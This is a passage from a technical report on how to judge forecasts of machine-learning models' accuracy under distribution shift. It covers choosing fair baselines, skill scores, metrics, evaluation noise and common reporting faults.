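| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The starting score for SWE-bench Verified comes from OpenAI's o3, which arrived after the survey's first figures.

The extrapolation was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. Repeating the starting scores would have been worse on all three, with errors of 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. The extrapolation was slightly more accurate than the survey median on the first two benchmarks, but far less accurate on RE-Bench. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only scores from agents that nobody had worked hard to improve, and they warned that their forecast might be too low.

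They also forecast that agents would match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year early, on five of the seven tasks. The result falls within the interval, but this is a weak test of the forecast because the interval spans almost eight years.

Several forecasters predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the best actual score at 74.5%. One possible reason such forecasts are too high is that the fitted curve leaves out an error floor. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that agents could eventually reach 100%, but Epoch AI found that the models it had run had solved only 87% of the problems between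 them. However, Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores down to 80%, since it estimates that 5–10% of the questions are faulty.

The AI Futures Project also graded a forecast of the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take people, that models can complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of its forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error. The first figure supports the underlying model, but a judge grading the forecast as published would have to use the second.

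### What a curve cannot anticipate

A scaling curve shows how a score changes with compute, but not why. Suppose larger models do better on a mathematics test. They might have memorised more solutions or become better at reasoning. Both explanations can produce the same curve, and extending it gives the same forecast for the next model. But we can't use the curve to predict how much the score would fall if the developer removed all solved problems from the training data, because the drop would be large under the first explanation and small under the second.

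The same limitation applies when developers change how they train models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that improved through more pretraining. They warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers train to use more computation while answering, might progress faster. Their forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low, which is consistent with that warning, though weak elicitation could also explain it. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, however, was too high.

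The evidence is clearer for mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This limit has stayed about the same over time for most tasks, but it has kept rising for mathematical reasoning. A curve fitted to older models would therefore underestimate the mathematics scores of newer models with the same compute. Krajewski and colleagues also caution that their formula describes models straight after pretraining, and that further training can change the relationship.

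Someone who predicts such a departure, including which tasks it will affect and by how much, can therefore beat the curve in a way that is hard to explain unless they know something about what training does. Beating the curve on an ordinary larger model is less impressive, especially for a developer with private results from small training runs, who could win just by fitting the same kind of curve to better data. The judge should therefore ask for those results and fit the baseline to them too.

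## Choosing the baselines for a given claim

A baseline should use the same information that the forecaster had. For example, if the forecaster is a developer with private results, the scaling curve should be fitted to those results. A forecaster with more data than the baseline may beat it for that reason alone, while one with less may lose to it despite understanding the model well.

The rule covers information that the forecaster could have used, even if they chose not to. A forecaster who was free to run the model on the target inputs could have computed ATC in minutes, so ATC is a fair baseline for their forecast however they made it.

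### What each baseline needs

| Information | Baselines it makes possible | Must someone run the model on the target inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ID results only | No change | No |
| The model's results on other OOD data | Average of those results | No |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Average confidence, DoC, ATC, agreement line | Yes, except for one version of the agreement line |
| Other models' labelled target results | Constant drop, previous model's score, accuracy line | No |
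| Smaller models' target results | Scaling curve | No |
| A few target labels | Accuracy on the labelled sample | Yes |

DoC, ATC, the constant drop and both kinds of line also need the model's ID accuracy. The chance baseline needs only the number of possible answers, so a judge can always include it.

The last column matters in a strict prediction evaluation. In Chan's procedure, the developer can't run the model on the test and so can't compute ATC, but the administrator can once the developer has committed to a forecast. The judge should then report two comparisons, one with ATC and one with baselines that use only what the developer had, such as predicting no change. The developer ought to beat those baselines. Losing to ATC is much less damaging, because ATC uses the model's confidence on inputs that the developer never saw. For the same reason, beating ATC is more impressive here than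 when the developer has full access.

ALine-S, the simpler agreement line, is the exception in the table. A forecaster can fit it using only other models, so a developer who receives the target inputs but is not allowed to run the model on them could still compute this baseline.

A method may need more data than it first appears to. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023) make several altered copies of each target input, for example by rotating a picture slightly, and record the largest share that the model puts in the same category. A forecaster can rank models by this score without labels, but to turn the score into an accuracy, Ng and colleagues fit a line to other models' labelled results on the target data. Anyone with those results could also have used a constant drop, or an accuracy line if the models' ID scores were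 comparable, so a forecast made this way has to beat those baselines as well as ATC.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

Even with matched information, a judge can't rely on a single baseline, because every estimator has to assume something about the shift. Garg and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with two bell curves.

Each input is a single number, x. In the ID data, inputs of class A follow a bell curve centred at -1, inputs of class B follow one centred at +1, and the two classes are equally common. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier outputs "B" only when x is above 1, which gives it an ID accuracy of 74%. In the target data, 90% of the inputs follow the curve centred at -1 and 10% follow the one centred at +1. The forecaster knows all this but has no target labels.

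Two explanations fit these facts equally well:

- Class A has become more common, and each class looks the same as before. This is called label shift. The classifier is right on 97.7% of class A and 50% of class B, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 97.7% + 0.1 × 50%, or 93%.
- Low values of x have become more common, but an input with a given x is as likely to be class B as it was before. This is called covariate shift. The classifier's accuracy is then 78%.

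The label-shift and covariate-shift explanations imply different class proportions for the same inputs. At x = 0, 10% of inputs belong to class B under label shift and 50% under covariate shift. Any method that uses only the unlabelled inputs must give the same forecast in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 7 points in one of them.

In this example, a classifier that divides the inputs at x = 0 gets 84% either way, the same as its ID accuracy. Garg and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the two accuracies differ for every classifier. Their general result still holds, because it requires only that they differ for at least one classifier.

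A forecaster who knows which explanation is true can calculate the model's accuracy on the shifted data by reweighting the labelled ID examples. Each example's weight is proportional to how much more common its class has become under label shift, or how much more common inputs like it have become under covariate shift. Forecasters rarely know which explanation is true, and the method has been less accurate than ATC on real data. Garg and colleagues tested a version that groups inputs by the model's confidence. Its MAE was 5.7 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on the rebuilt ImageNet and sketches, compared with 2.9 and 0.8 for ATC.

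They also tried using the disagreement between two networks directly as an estimate of error. The estimate was off by 4.8 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 but by 17.9 on Amazon reviews, where ATC was off by 1.6. The agreement line is a stronger method and beat ATC on most of the shifts Baek and colleagues compared.

### Labelling a small sample

A judge who can label target inputs doesn't have to guess what kind of shift has occurred. They can label a random sample and use the model's accuracy on it as a forecast for the rest. Published comparisons often omit this baseline, although it is simple and has a known error. If the model's true accuracy is p and the sample has n inputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 labels and 2.0 with 400.

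An accuracy estimate from labelled examples has an average absolute error of about 0.8 times its standard error, so a judge can convert any other forecast's error into the number of labels that would give the same average error. For a model with 80% accuracy, ATC's error of 2.9 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 is equivalent to using about 120 labels, and its error of 0.8 points on the rebuilt ImageNet and sketches is equivalent to about 1,600. But on new subgroups of objects in BREEDS, ATC was off by 18.3 points. Six labels would give a smaller error on average, even at 50% accuracy, where small samples are least precise.

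Suppose an analyst studies a tumour detector for months and typically forecasts its accuracy at new hospitals to within 5 points. A pathologist who labelled 50 random slides from each hospital would do about as well, without knowing anything about the detector. The analyst's method might still be useful if it worked before any slides arrived, when labelling is impossible.

A labelled sample requires running the model on target inputs and seeing some of the results, so the developer can't use one in a strict prediction evaluation. The administrator can compute this baseline with almost no extra work by using a random part of the graded test to predict the results on the rest.

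Small samples are less useful for claims about rare groups and for rankings of similar models. If a group makes up 5% of the target data, a sample of 400 contains only about 20 of its members, and at 60% accuracy the standard error for the group is 11 points. The judge should sample from that group separately. For rankings, 50 labels can't reliably separate models whose accuracies differ by two points.

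### The widest comparison of methods

*ODP-Bench*, by Yu and colleagues, is the widest test of methods that need no target labels. It covers ten methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. Four of the methods are ATC, DoC, agreement and neighbourhood invariance (Ng and colleagues). Two more, COT and its variant COTT, compare the model's predicted labels on the target inputs with the true labels in the ID data. The other four calculate scores from the size or spread of the model's outputs or internal representations.

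Yu and colleagues measured how well each method ranked models by their true accuracy on each dataset. Some earlier studies ranked only models with the same architecture and often got correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues ranked different architectures together, which is harder but closer to the choice a user faces. They called a method effective on a dataset if its rank correlation was above 0.7.

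| Target data | Models | ATC | Agreement | DoC | COTT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 57 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.884 | 0.990 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet (ImageNet-V2) | 109 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.986 | 5 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 90 | 0.983 | 0.979 | -0.738 | 0.979 | 6 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 90 | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.172 | 0.955 | 4 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1) | 57 | 0.717 | 0.850 | 0.423 | 0.718 | 4 |
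| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 90 | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.341 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Hospital slides (Camelyon17) | 90 | 0.296 | -0.637 | -0.506 | 0.668 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | 30 | 0.219 | 0.473 | 0.825 | -0.883 | 1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 30 | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.369 | -0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 30 | 0.052 | -0.530 | -0.752 | -0.853 | 1 |

Across all 29 datasets, agreement was effective on 20, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. DoC was effective on only five, but this may understate how well it works, because Yu and colleagues describe their DoC score as only the change in average confidence, whereas the full DoC forecast also includes ID accuracy.

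Results differ much more between datasets than between the best methods. On the rebuilt ImageNet, ATC and agreement ranked the models almost perfectly. On Camelyon17, models that agreed more with the others tended to be less accurate, and ATC's ranking was poor.

The three datasets at the bottom of the table contain spurious correlations. As target data, Yu and colleagues used only the group in each dataset where models usually do worst: waterbirds on land, men with blond hair, and women who are ill. Models trained on CelebA learn that blond hair goes with being female, so they confidently label blond men as not blond. COT and COTT have a further problem because they assume that the mix of classes hardly changes, whereas every member of each target group has the same correct answer.

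To check whether small groups were themselves the problem, Yu and colleagues divided PACS, the collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, by type of object. These groups have no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation of five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 on every group, which suggests that the spurious correlations caused the problem.

These results give a judge little basis for picking one method for such shifts. DoC was the only effective method on Waterbirds, but its ranking was nearly reversed on CheXpert. With only 30 models, a correlation between about -0.36 and 0.36 could easily arise by chance, and some of the 30 differ only in their random seed. It is safer to compute several baselines and to assume that any of them could fail.

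### The missing baseline

The ten methods in *ODP-Bench* don't include plain ID accuracy, and Yu and colleagues report no absolute errors. Their results therefore can't show whether any method beats predicting no change in accuracy, or even whether it ranks models better than ID accuracy does. This gap is serious on the rebuilt ImageNet, where ID and OOD accuracy lie so close to a line that ranking models by ID accuracy would also give a correlation near 1. ATC uses ID accuracy to set its threshold, so its correlation of 0.993 may reflect little else.

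*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi et al., 2022) tested how well measures taken on ID data predict OOD error, using more than 31,000 fine-tuned image classifiers and 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Classification error was the best predictor, with an average rank correlation of about 0.49. Error on artificially corrupted ID images came close, at 0.44. But corruption error had a correlation of only 0.01 with the part of OOD error that ID error did not already predict. Corruption tests may therefore add little to ID accuracy as a predictor of performance on a natural shift.

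A correlation of 0.49 also leaves much unexplained. Some pairs of datasets gave a rising line, while others gave a vertical strip, a flat line near zero or a shapeless cloud. Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling trend, but Teney and colleagues found one when they looked for it with specially trained models.

Predicting no change from ID to OOD accuracy would have been a poor forecast of the accuracy itself. Average error was 10–15% on ID data and 36–44% on OOD data, depending on the architecture. Subtracting 27 points from ID accuracy would have predicted every architecture's average OOD accuracy to within 3 points, although it would have been much further off on individual datasets.

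One predictor, the model's average result on other OOD datasets for the same task, did better than ID error. For example, someone forecasting how a model trained on photographs will do on sketches could use its average accuracy on paintings and clip art. This baseline suits Chan's procedure particularly well because the administrator gives the developer the results of some initial evaluations. If those include results on OOD data, the judge should use the average of those OOD results as a baseline.

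Unlabelled target inputs can also provide information that ID accuracy doesn't. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab trained about 12,000 networks on rotated digits, PACS, and VLCS, a set of photographs from different collections. They compared ID error with the entropy of the networks' predictions on the target inputs, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many answers.

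| Predictor of OOD error | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ID error | 0.712 |
| Entropy on target inputs | 0.734 |
| Both, with one formula for all datasets | 0.777 |
| Both, with a separate formula for each training and test source | 0.812 |
| A theoretical distance between ID and target data | About 0.15 |

The separate formulas require labelled target results from other models, so only the 0.777 is a fair comparison for a forecaster who lacks those results. Entropy's small lead over ID error came entirely from the rotated digits, where entropy scored 0.853 and ID error scored 0.744. On PACS and VLCS, ID error was the better predictor. Vedantam and colleagues had expected more from the theoretical distance, which comes from a well-known bound on OOD error. The distance measures how easily a classifier can tell ID inputs from target inputs, but a model can do well on target inputs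 that look very different from ID inputs.

### Recommended baselines

Judges should fix the set of baselines before they see any results, because if they pick the best of several afterwards, its score will be partly due to luck. The table assumes that the forecaster had the information each baseline needs. If the forecaster did not have it, judges can still compute the baseline but should report it separately.

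| Type of shift | Baselines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test set | Accuracy line, agreement line, ATC | On most such sets, all three usually come within a few points |
| Artificial corruption | Agreement line, ATC, results at milder strengths | Confidence and agreement work well, and milder corruptions show the trend |
| New place or institution | Constant drop, ATC, agreement line, at least 100 labels | The same methods did very well on satellite images and badly on hospital slides |
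| New subgroups of familiar categories | Constant drop, ATC, at least 100 labels | Models are often confidently wrong, so ATC's forecasts can be far off |
| Familiar groups in new proportions | ID accuracy for each group, reweighted to the new proportions | If nothing else changes, this gives the right answer |
| Spurious correlation that weakens or reverses | The same reweighting, ATC, labels from the worst group | ATC and agreement may miss the whole drop |
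| New task for a language model | Average score on other tasks, other models' scores on the new task, 50 labels | A confidence threshold from one task may not suit another |

Reweighting is a strong baseline, but someone has to identify the groups. For example, the accuracy of the bird classifiers that rely on the background falls from 95% to 68% when 30% of birds appear on the wrong background. If the forecaster knew that the test would vary the backgrounds, the judge should measure ID accuracy separately for birds on the right and wrong backgrounds and reweight. This would forecast about 68% without any study of the model's internals. If the forecaster discovered the shortcut by studying the model, giving the baseline the same groups would give it the insight being tested. The fair baselines are then ATC and the agreement line, which both forecast 95%.

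The type of claim matters as well:

- **The accuracy of one model.** Use the baselines for the type of shift, and compare absolute errors. A method that ranks models well may be useless here.
- **Which of several models will do best.** Rank the models by ID accuracy, then by ATC. No change and a constant drop both give the same order as ID accuracy, so running both adds nothing.
- **That a training method makes a model robust.** Use the accuracy line and the same model without the method, since a model can be above the line only because its ID accuracy is poor.
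- **That a model will fail on a particular group.** Use other models' average accuracy on that group. If they all fail on it, predicting one more failure takes no knowledge of the model.
- **How often a model will behave in some way.** Use the previous version's rate and the average rate of other models. After fine-tuning, use no change and the usual effect of similar training.
- **How a larger model will perform.** Use the largest existing model's score and a scaling curve fitted to the target task. The first guards against a curve that shoots up from a few scores near zero.

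If a judge has time for only three baselines for an accuracy forecast, good choices are the no-change baseline, ATC and a sample of 100 labels. The no-change baseline needs almost no data. ATC needs only one model and is among the most accurate methods on many shifts. The labelled sample has an error of about 3 points at 80% accuracy, and it remains accurate when a spurious correlation misleads ATC.

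## Scoring a forecast against the baselines

Once a judge has chosen the baselines, comparing a forecaster with them takes five steps:

1. Write down the shifts, the baselines and the metric (the measure of error) before anyone makes a forecast.
2. Record every forecast before the results exist.
3. Score the forecaster and the baselines on the same shifts, with the same metric.
4. Compare their errors shift by shift.
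5. Report the gain over each baseline and how uncertain it is.

The first two steps amount to preregistration, in which scientists record their analysis plan before analysing the data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) recommends two-stage preregistration for all work that predicts outcomes. Researchers register the question, test data, metrics and baselines before training any model, then register again before opening the test set. In a prediction evaluation, the second stage is a natural time to hand over the forecasts and a frozen copy of any code that produced them.

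The metric has to be chosen before the forecast is scored, because anyone who chooses it afterwards could make the same result look either excellent or modest. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, researchers used facts about the person who wrote a social media post to predict how far the post would spread. When they predicted whether it would get at least ten re-posts, accuracy was close to 100%, because very few posts get that many. When they predicted the number of re-posts, R-squared was about 35%.

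Chan points out that a developer who runs the test evaluations could alter the results to fit its forecasts better, so someone else should run or check the evaluations.

### The skill score

The skill score expresses the forecaster's gain over a baseline as a single number:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean absolute error / baseline's mean absolute error).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who does only as well as the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse has a negative score. Suppose a forecaster, the no-change forecast and ATC have these errors on five shifts, in percentage points:

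| Shift | Forecaster | No change | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

The forecaster's skill is 1 − 2.4/8.4 = 0.71 against the no-change baseline and 1 − 2.4/2.4 = 0 against ATC. The second score matters more if the forecaster could have run the model on the target inputs, because ATC would then have given equally accurate forecasts after a few minutes of computing.

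The judge should average the errors across shifts before dividing the forecaster's by the baseline's. Averaging a separate ratio for each shift gives too much weight to shifts where the baseline is almost exactly right. If ATC missed one shift by 0.1 points and the forecaster missed it by 2, the ratio for that shift would be 20, which could dominate the average even if the forecaster did well on the other four.

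For metrics where higher is better, *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives a more general formula:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score).

The guide's invented example is a year of rain forecasts that are right on 304 of 365 days. Random forecasts that predict rain as often as these do would be right on about 209 days, so skill against chance is 95/156, or 0.61. It rained on only 105 days, so always forecasting a dry day would have been right on 260. Skill against that baseline is 44/105, or 0.42.

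### Comparing errors shift by shift

Some shifts are hard for every forecaster. Subtracting the forecaster's error from the baseline's on each shift removes much of this shared difficulty. In the example, the forecaster's error is smaller than the no-change baseline's by 6, 7, 4, 8 and 5 points, an average of 6.0 with a standard error of 0.7. Treating the two columns of errors as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.3. With only five shifts, a 95% interval for the average gain extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from 4 to 8 points.

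The differences against ATC are 0, −1, 2, −1 and 0, which average zero with an interval from −1.5 to 1.5. Five cases are too few to tell whether the forecaster is better or worse than ATC on shifts like these, and it could be somewhat either. To conclude that the two are equally good, a judge has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such preset bounds to test whether a model's behaviour has changed. With a bound of half a point and equally variable differences, the judge would need about 26 shifts to reach that conclusion.

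The skill score needs a measure of uncertainty too, because it can be unstable in small samples. A quick check is to recalculate the score with each shift left out in turn. Skill against no change stays between 0.70 and 0.73, but skill against ATC ranges from −0.22 to 0.11. With more shifts, the judge can use a bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times on shifts drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed.

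Pairing also helps when the forecast is that one model will beat another. If both models answer the same questions, the judge can compare them question by question. *Cold Case* (2019) gives an example with classifiers of handwritten digits. On the same test images, a difference in error rate of 0.04 percentage points was enough to show that one classifier was worse. Non-overlapping error bars would have required a difference about ten times as large.

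### Choosing the metric

Absolute error suits a forecast of a single accuracy figure. Root mean square error gives large misses more weight, which makes sense if they are especially harmful, but it can encourage forecasters to make cautious forecasts.

Neither metric shows whether forecasts are too high or too low. Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous capability may be worse than overestimating it, but that penalising underestimates more heavily would give developers a reason to exaggerate. One of Chan's suggestions is to look for consistent overestimation across several evaluations. The judge can do this by reporting the mean signed error alongside the mean absolute error.

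Rank correlation suits a claim about which model will do best. The judge should calculate it separately for each dataset. Suppose ten models score about 90% on an easy dataset and 50% on a hard one. A forecaster who predicts 90% for every model on the easy dataset and 50% for every model on the hard one would get a high correlation across the twenty results, even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between the models.

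#### Probabilities

In Chan's licensing example, the developer answers "yes" or "no" to whether the model will succeed at each task. Asking for a probability instead gives the judge more information, but absolute error is the wrong way to score it. Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 70% chance of success. The expected absolute error from stating a probability p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the developer does best by claiming to be certain. The expected Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and result) is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7, so it rewards the developer for reporting the probability they believe.

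The log score also rewards honesty. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. It punishes confident mistakes much more severely:

| Stated chance of success, when the model fails | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The log score is a good choice when false certainty would be dangerous, for example in forecasts of whether a model will help with a weapon. But a single wrong answer of 100% can ruin a forecaster's average, so the judge may want to limit answers to between 1% and 99%.

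Like absolute error, both scores need a baseline. If a model succeeds at nine tasks in ten, forecasting a 90% chance of success every time gives a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent. A developer who scores 0.08 has a skill of only 0.11 against that baseline. *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill, and the more cases the judge needs.

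#### How R-squared misleads

Many papers on forecasting OOD accuracy report R-squared, which can be high even when the forecasts are useless. Suppose six models score 70%, 71%, 72%, 73%, 74% and 35%, and the forecasts are 74%, 73%, 72%, 71%, 70% and 35%. R-squared is 0.97, because the fitted line mainly has to connect one very bad model with a cluster of good ones. The rank correlation is −0.14, because the forecaster puts the five good models in reverse order.

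Yu and colleagues plot three real cases from *ODP-Bench*, including the reversed trend already mentioned:

| Method and target data | R-squared | Rank correlation | What the plot looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo, photographs of household and office objects | 0.912 | 0.475 | A few models below 40% accuracy, far from the rest |
| MDE, art images | 0.881 | −0.911 | A tight line with the wrong slope |
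| Dispersion, product images | 0.475 | 0.793 | A rising trend that is not straight |

All three methods calculate a score from a model's outputs or internal representations. For the product images, R-squared is low even though the ranking is fairly useful. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer rank correlation, but it doesn't measure the size of the errors. A judge assessing a forecast of accuracy still needs the absolute error. A scatter plot would show all three problems.

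### The noise limit

Even someone who understood a model perfectly couldn't predict which questions will happen to be in a test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n independent items as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% accuracy on 2,000 items, roughly the size of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, that is ±1.3 percentage points.

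This leaves little room for improvement where the baseline is already good. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how accurate the model would be on unlimited items of this kind. The model's score on these 2,000 items would still differ from that figure by about 0.5 points on average. If the baseline is off by one point, the forecaster's expected skill is therefore only about 0.5. If the baseline is off by ten points, it is about 0.95. A test meant to detect understanding should therefore use shifts where the baselines have large errors.

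The formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model gets 30 out of 30 questions right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while an exact method gives an interval from 88% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

With language models, some of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. The judge can reduce this noise by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, which has only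 164 programming problems, have to differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

#### Why a fitted line can do better than the limit

The limit applies to someone who knows only the model's underlying accuracy. A baseline that uses other models' results on the same test items can do better, because models tend to fail on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

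If a test set happens to contain too many hard images, most models' scores fall together. A line fitted to reference models' scores on the same images falls too, so its forecast already reflects part of this bad luck. For models of similar accuracy, these two percentages imply that the noise around such a line is a little over a third smaller than the noise in a single model's score. A forecaster who hasn't seen the reference models' results can't make this correction. Losing to the line by a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster misunderstands the model.

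### Common faults and how they show

#### Counting the same case many times

A study can include thousands of forecasts but very few shifts. Miller and colleagues fitted their line for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 to 1,060 models. This is strong evidence about that shift, but only one case for judging how well such lines work on new shifts.

Correlated errors can make the effective number of cases much smaller than the number of forecasts. If the errors of m forecasts on one shift have a correlation of r, the forecasts are equivalent to about m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Suppose someone forecasts the accuracy of 50 checkpoints from one training run on each of five shifts, and r is 0.9. The 250 forecasts are then equivalent to between five and six independent ones.

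A sign of this fault is an error bar that is very narrow for the number of shifts. Calculating uncertainty over whole shifts fixes the fault. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) does the equivalent when testing a formula for how a model's quality changes with a resource. It makes 2,025 predictions by hiding one point at a time on 117 curves, but calculates uncertainty over whole curves. It also reports that interpolating between measured points beat the formula on 74.4% of the curves.

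Test items can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small.

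Similar models can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. If someone fits a method to some models and tests it on others from the same family, its errors may be smaller than they would be on a new family. A judge can check for this by leaving whole families out of the fitting and testing the method on them.

#### Choosing the weakest baseline afterwards

In the five-shift example, a forecaster could report only the skill of 0.71 against the no-change baseline and leave out the skill of zero against ATC. A large gain over one easy baseline, with no mention of others that are just as simple to compute, is a sign of this. A less obvious version is to include a strong baseline but implement it carelessly. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. With ATC, for example, a forecaster might set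 the threshold on too few ID examples. Having the judge compute the baselines avoids both problems.

#### Tuning on target labels

A forecaster who has seen some target results can adjust a method until it fits them, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a method, each with an even chance of beating the baseline on any shift. If the versions are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one wins on all five shifts. A sign of this problem is that a method does very well on the shifts its makers used to develop it and much worse on a new one. The judge should freeze the method and test it on at least one shift whose results nobody has seen.

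#### Test items in the training data

If a model was trained on the target items, its score partly reflects memory, and the no-change forecast may look much better than it would on fresh data. A forecaster who correctly expected a large drop on fresh data would then score worse than the no-change forecast. Signs of this problem are that the model scores far above the line fitted to its reference models, or that its score falls sharply when someone rewrites the questions.

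When the forecaster is a language model, its training data might contain the published results. The judge can guard against this by using unpublished results or results from after the model was trained.

#### Reporting only the wins

Leaving out a few shifts can change whether a forecaster appears to beat a baseline. In the example, reporting only shifts 1, 3 and 5 would raise the forecaster's skill against ATC from 0 to 0.29.

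Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can change a method's ranking. They tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then looked for selections that favoured each method. When four datasets, a typical number in such papers, were chosen to suit each method, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

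*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how hand-picking datasets can make a bad method look good. It tests a deliberately silly way of comparing time series, which discards the first quarter of each one. The method beat the baseline on all 20 hand-picked datasets but did badly on the full archive. The paper also quotes researchers who used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets, and points out that an outsider can't know whether they chose the 48 before seeing any results. An unexplained subset of a standard collection is therefore a warning sign, even if the choice was innocent. If forecasters write a dated list of shifts before making their first forecast, anyone can check that the report includes them all.

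## Four claims of understanding compared with simple baselines

The four studies in this section each test a method that might reveal how a model generalises, and compare it with at least one simple baseline. In several cases the researchers didn't run the most informative baseline, though their published figures sometimes show how it would have performed.

### Attention patterns and training settings

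Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, claim that patterns inside a model, observed only on ID data, can predict which rule it will follow on OOD data. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
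- Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, so at no point may more brackets have closed than opened.

The string "(())" is valid under both rules, and "((()" is valid under neither. The OOD strings, such as "())(", are valid only under the counting rule. Li and colleagues treat "invalid" as the right answer for these strings, so a model that follows the nesting rule scores 100% on them and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

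All 270 models had at least 99% ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracies covered the whole range from 0% to 100%. A no-change forecast would therefore be nearly the same for every model.

Li and colleagues looked instead at attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how much weight it gives to each earlier symbol. In some models, a head's attention at the end of the string distinguished points where too many brackets had closed from other points. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant ID strings, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

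The natural baseline uses only hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. These models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. The settings matter a great deal, since no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Li and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the three hyperparameters and compared it with the head rule and with a prediction program that used 15 summary figures about attention. The scores are AUROCs for distinguishing the models that learned the nesting rule from the others, so 0.5 is chance.

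| What the forecast uses | Random held-out models | Held-out models with the same depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |

On random held-out models, hyperparameters alone predicted a model's rule clearly better than its attention did.

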